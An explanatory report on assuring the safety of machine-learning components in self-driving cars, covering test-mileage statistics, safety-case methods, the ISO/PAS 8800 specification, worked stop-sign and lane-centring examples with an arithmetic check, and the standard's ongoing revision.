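A company that relied on test driving to avoid much of this work would need to drive millions of kilometres. Suppose it wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars average at least 3.85 million km between collisions. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of driving a distance D without one is e^(−D/L), where L is the average distance between collisions. This probability falls to 5% when D is about three times L, so the company needs about 11.6 million km without a collision. A single collision raises the requirement to about 18 million km. A hundred cars that each covered 100,000 km a year would need about 14 months to drive the collision-free distance, and they would have to start again after any software change that might affect safety.

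This is a serious obstacle for a small test fleet, but the largest operator, Waymo, now drives far enough to learn about ordinary crashes. Its taxis have covered many times 11.6 million km in several American cities without a human driver, and it reports fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on comparable roads. The taxis have had collisions, so the collision-free calculation does not apply directly, but a company can allow for collisions if it drives far enough. Over 270 million miles (about 435 million km), for example, it could have about 95 collisions of the kind it was counting and still support the 3.85 million km claim.

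Deaths are harder to assess because they are much rarer. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its fleet is no worse, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death, or about 395 million with one. A record of 270 million miles would therefore be enough only if there were no deaths, and a small operator may never drive that far.

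The miles also come from many versions of the software. A new version may well be better than the last, but the company cannot establish that from the old miles alone. It needs the design and performance claims to give it reason to believe that the update did not introduce a weakness.

New conditions raise a similar problem. If a company with a long and good record on city streets then lets its cars use freeways, regulators can learn little from that record about what the cars will do when a construction crew has closed a freeway lane.

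The most basic limitation is that a company gets hundreds of millions of driverless miles only after somebody has decided to let the cars drive without a human behind the wheel, so that first decision needs other evidence. Waymo's record is strong evidence about the service it has been running. For a new company, a new city or a new model, the decision still has to rest mainly on the safety case.

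### Arguing against the safety case, and keeping it up to date

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, the paper for the 2026 symposium, Burton and colleagues propose several additions to conventional safety cases. One is to include counter-arguments in the case. Safety engineers often call a specific reason for doubting a claim a *defeater*. For example, if the company claims that the detector's test images represent the ODD, a reviewer might write that the test crews mostly drove around midday. The company then has to answer the objection with evidence or leave it visibly unanswered.

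This discipline is useful because the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, but it doesn't produce a probability. In an older method that Herd and Burton describe, a claim has a confidence of 3/5 if engineers have eliminated three of its five listed defeaters. That score doesn't mean the claim has a 60% chance of being true, since either of the remaining defeaters might be enough to invalidate it, and there may be a sixth that nobody has thought of.

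Another proposal is to model cause and effect in the car's environment, using *structural causal world models*. A structural causal model lists the relevant variables and describes how each depends on its causes. Engineers can then ask what would happen if they changed one variable and left the rest of the mechanism alone. In a northern city in winter, for example, low sun weakens the detector at the same time of day that children come home from school. A company that treated glare and the number of pedestrians as unrelated would underestimate how often glare occurs when many people are on the street. With a causal model, it could look for such combinations before the car meets them. The level 4 doubt remains, because the model leaves out anything nobody has thought of, such as a new kind of scooter.

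The authors also want operators and regulators to monitor the system throughout its life. Burton and McDermid had argued for such *through-life assurance* in 2023, and Burton and Herd describe how it could work for a machine learning model. Developers first repeat a cycle of data collection, training, testing and safety analysis. After launch, the company uses observations from the road to update the argument. It can revise the safety case and relax some restrictions if the observations confirm its assumptions, perhaps allowing the car to drive at dusk. But if they reveal an unknown triggering condition, the company may have to narrow the ODD or withdraw the car until it has a new argument.

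Monitoring of this kind is probably the best way to address doubts that no test before launch can remove. It also involves the public in collecting the evidence, so the initial restrictions have to be tight enough to limit the harm if something unexpected happens. Regulators' involvement in the monitoring also matters because an operator that loses money whenever it narrows the ODD has a motive to interpret ambiguous observations favourably.

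Burton and colleagues warn that end-to-end learning and agentic AI will make assurance harder still. An end-to-end system may have no separate pedestrian detector whose output engineers can specify, test and compare with radar. Agentic AI plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, so its possible actions are hard to list in advance. In both cases, engineers can make and check fewer claims about the system's parts or behaviour.

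## ISO/PAS 8800 and the requirements it asks for

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a 172-page specification for AI in series-production road vehicles. Car makers can use it alongside research papers when they assemble a safety case. ISO's catalogue lists it as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024).

PAS stands for *publicly available specification*, a type of document that ISO uses when an industry needs guidance quickly. A PAS needs consensus within a working group or an outside organisation. It lasts at most six years, and ISO may then turn it into a full International Standard or withdraw it.

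The ISO/PAS 8800 project began on 10 September 2021, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards institute (*Road vehicles*, 2021). The responsible committee is working group 14 of ISO/TC 22/SC 32, the subcommittee for electrical and electronic components in road vehicles. Burton, the group's convenor, also led the project, as he told the University of York in 2024. The text is the committee's, so it does not necessarily reflect his personal view.

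ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety-related systems that use AI in road vehicles other than mopeds. It concentrates on machine learning but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. It also sets no acceptable error rate for a pedestrian detector or anything else. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too fast, for such detailed requirements. Each project therefore has to make its own assurance argument, and the specification describes how to produce one.

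### Its place among the other standards

*Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the British Standards Institution (BSI), originally proposed filling the gaps that AI leaves in ISO 26262 while staying compatible with ISO 21448. The published text follows this plan, so developers apply ISO 26262 with changes for AI to malfunctions and an extended version of the ideas in ISO 21448 to insufficiencies.

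ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO 21448 concerns only functions that need to understand the vehicle's surroundings. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) deals with a similar case, a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery, and explains that ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are enough for a system without complex sensors. The first step is to decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 can still cover without changes.

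Two other documents are closely related to ISO/PAS 8800. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in safety functions in any industry. It classifies AI systems by what they are used for and by how far existing safety standards can be applied to their technology. The ISO/PAS 8800 committee adapted much of the report's general framework to vehicles but did not adopt its classes. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that a document with requirements on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, is in preparation. ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems as a whole, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. ISO had not finished ISO/TS 5083 when it published ISO/PAS 8800.

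### The lifecycle, with a stop sign as the example

The specification organises the work as a cycle that developers go through several times. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, Hawkins (2025), the York researcher behind the 2011 confidence arguments, works through most of it using a camera system that recognises road signs. The car in the example has to stop at stop signs.

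Engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They then work out what the network must achieve to meet that limit, given its frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance. Hawkins concludes that the network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, placing it within 1.2 metres of its true position. He also limits false detections, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

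The specification requires developers to trace each refined requirement to something outside the model, such as a requirement on the AI system, a critical scenario or a known cause of insufficiencies. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists insufficiencies found during operation among the inputs to the requirements, so they can change after launch. If the model meets its requirements only in some conditions, developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

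The 95% requirement sets no limit on how long an error may last. A network could meet it by detecting the same 95 signs out of 100 in every frame and never detecting the other five. For safety, that is much worse than missing every sign in one frame out of 20.

During design, developers have to justify their choice of AI technology, add measures against its remaining errors, and examine how the computer in the car differs from the one they trained the model on. Hawkins translates his three requirements into a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. It makes models easy to compare, but Burton warned in 2022 that combined scores are of limited use for safety. Hawkins does say that developers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three requirements.

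ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset almost as a component with its own lifecycle. Developers write requirements for the images, analyse how gaps in them could make the car unsafe, and maintain the dataset after launch. Hawkins has about 52,000 images from German roads for a car that will drive in Britain, so he removes signs that British roads don't have. He also generates synthetic images of heavy rain, which is too rare in the dataset.

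One of his data requirements is to have samples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. His categories give 1,728 combinations of these six features. With 43 types of sign in the collection, there are up to about 74,000 cases, which is more than the number of images. Many combinations hardly ever occur, such as thick fog with strong glare. Somebody has to decide which ones to leave out, and this decision affects safety as much as any test result.

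*Verification and validation.* Developers test the model alone and then as part of the complete AI system, using test cases with pass and fail criteria. They also check that the system does its job in the vehicle. In Hawkins's example, people who did not develop the model create the verification images and include difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model stays above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5. Developers would typically report such a limit to the vehicle team, which could have the car slow down or stop driving in thicker fog.

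*Safety analysis and the next iteration.* The developers then analyse the errors found in testing. Suppose most of the missed signs stand behind branches. The cause might be a shortage of such images, which calls for new data, or a camera that sits too low, which calls for a different design. Either way, the tests have to start again. The August 2024 draft of ISO's specification includes a worked example of one technique for this stage, *system-theoretic process analysis*. Engineers using it draw the system as a set of control loops and ask which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances.

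In the operation phase, after launch, the company collects data from the road, evaluates any new risk and takes countermeasures. If it retrains the model, it must validate and approve the new version before sending it to cars. It also re-evaluates the assurance argument periodically. Hawkins's example stops before this phase.

Much of this resembles Burton's earlier work. Like his 2022 paper, the specification combines a cause-and-effect chain with categories of evidence. Its periodic re-evaluation is close to the through-life assurance that he and McDermid proposed in 2023. The sample assurance argument in the 2024 draft marks points that need a confidence argument, a method Burton and colleagues adopted from Hawkins in 2019. These similarities do not show that Burton influenced the specification, because a committee negotiated the text and several of the ideas are older than his papers.

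### From a target for the car to a target for the network

The lifecycle starts from safety requirements already assigned to the AI system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this starting point. The specification assumes that engineers have broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its components. For Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request, the paper finds that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not provide such a breakdown.

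The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. But the criticism still applies if those standards also fail to show where a figure like 95% should come from.

A study from York shows what the missing derivation might look like. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and four colleagues, including Burton, traced requirements for a lane-centring function from the whole car down to the network. They present the study as a complement to AMLAS, York's guidance on assuring machine learning, not as an application of ISO/PAS 8800.

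The car is 1.8 m wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h) on an American highway. The lane is 3.7 m wide, which leaves 0.95 m on each side when the car is centred. A network finds the lane markings in the camera image. A tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the middle of the lane, and a controller steers.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay inside the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
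| Perception | An error in lateral position above 0.66 m may last no more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker may extrapolate from old detections for no more than 0.94 seconds |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |
| Network | Average squared error in the position of detected markings below 0.66 m |

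Recall here is the proportion of real lane markings that the network reports, and precision is the proportion of its reported markings that are real. A failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one failure in 100 million hours, or about 11 billion km at this speed. No company could confirm that rate by test driving, so companies need requirements on the parts they can test.

A conventional requirement would be that the detector shall output lane positions when lane markings are visible. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that this is not enough for a component that is sometimes wrong. Their template adds what to measure, the threshold, the number of frames, the permitted probability of failure, the confidence in the requirement, and the conditions in which it applies. It also limits consecutive errors, which addresses the weakness in the stop-sign requirement. The 94-frame limit corresponds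 to 0.94 seconds, or 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car covers about 44 m.

The authors also divide the ODD into *partial operational domains*. Developers might begin with a highway in sunshine, then add rain, and continue until the domains together cover every condition that affects the network. They record the conditions they leave out, such as air temperature, so that a reviewer can question the choice. Each set of performance requirements applies to named domains, so developers could detect a weakness in low sun even if the network's average performance over the whole day was good.

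### Checking the arithmetic

The authors leave their full derivations for a later paper. The independent check below reproduces some of their figures but also finds problems.

The accuracy requirement starts from a limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the probability that an error lasts for 143 frames. The authors assume that the error probability P grows by 5% with each frame. Multiplying the probabilities for all the frames reproduces their result:

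P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which gives P < 0.027

However, with P at 0.027, the factors exceed 1 after about 74 frames and the last one is more than 27, although no probability can be greater than 1. Capping the factors at 1 raises the limit on P to about 0.24, nearly nine times as high.

The model is also too optimistic about the first few frames, so the authors were not simply too strict. After the network gets one frame wrong, the model gives the next frame only a 2.8% chance of being wrong too, even though it arrives a hundredth of a second later and looks almost the same. If the chance that an error continues is instead 90% each time, and P is 0.027, the probability of 143 wrong frames in a row is about 9 × 10⁻⁹, some 14 times the limit. If the chance is 99%, the probability is more than half a percent. The result depends almost entirely on how long errors persist,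 which a developer would have to measure.

The limit also applies to a single run of 143 frames, while an hour contains about 2,500 such runs. If each run had a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the failure rate would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly 320 times what the perception requirement allows.

For the tracker, the authors limit the proportion of frames without a detected marking to 0.798, counting both frames where the network misses a marking and frames that have none. This figure is correct if all 94 frames are independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But their own model for the 0.027 limit assumes that errors are related over time.

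The final accuracy of 0.889 allows errors in 11.1% of frames, about four times the 2.7% that the calculation permits. Shahbeigi and colleagues attribute the difference to other safeguards in the system and to validation results, but they don't calculate how much these contribute. The accuracy requirement also has no practical effect, because any network with recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 has an accuracy above 0.905 on the same data and so already meets it.

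The recall and precision figures are given without a derivation. The two limits alone would allow a recall as low as 0.88 and a precision as low as 0.87, so the figures must depend on some further assumption. The position requirement has a simpler flaw. Squared error is measured in square metres, so a value of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 m, which is more than the 0.66 m error allowed for the tracker.

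These figures are not a suitable basis for building a lane-centring system. The method is sounder than the figures, because an outsider can trace the reasoning from the edge of the lane to the network and find its weak steps. A reviewer could not have checked a requirement of 88.9% accuracy stated without that reasoning.

### Other criticism, and the revision under way

An outside assessment, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), calls ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning among the standards it compares. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. The paper concludes that even together, the standards do not fully cover the limitations of these networks, because the limitations are so varied.

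*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) makes a more specific complaint about large language models. It notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on *value alignment*, the problem of making a system pursue what people actually want. It finds the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles. One of the suggested measures, an ethical framework, remains untested in safety-critical settings. The criticism is fair because the stated scope of ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to any AI method, but it matters less for a company that uses AI only for a narrow task such as detecting stop signs.

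Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) are more enthusiastic in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*. At a European Space Agency conference, they argued that most of ISO/PAS 8800's technical content would be useful outside the car industry. They also praised the committee for addressing the particular problems of AI instead of patching a conventional method. They argue for the approach but do not address the objections about missing component targets or language models.

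ISO is already replacing the document. ISO gave it the status "to be revised" on 10 February 2026 and has since abandoned a plan to split it into two new specifications. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for full International Standards instead. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the terms and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain the lifecycle and the requirements that apply to every kind of AI. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning, and would be a natural place to deal with language models.

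Working group 14 also began two technical reports on 2 June 2026. One will apply the specification to automotive examples, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). The other, listed in DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), could matter more for the problems in the lane-centring study, where the hardest step was choosing a metric and justifying its threshold. Both new standards are at the first stage after registration, so companies still have to work from the 2024 text.
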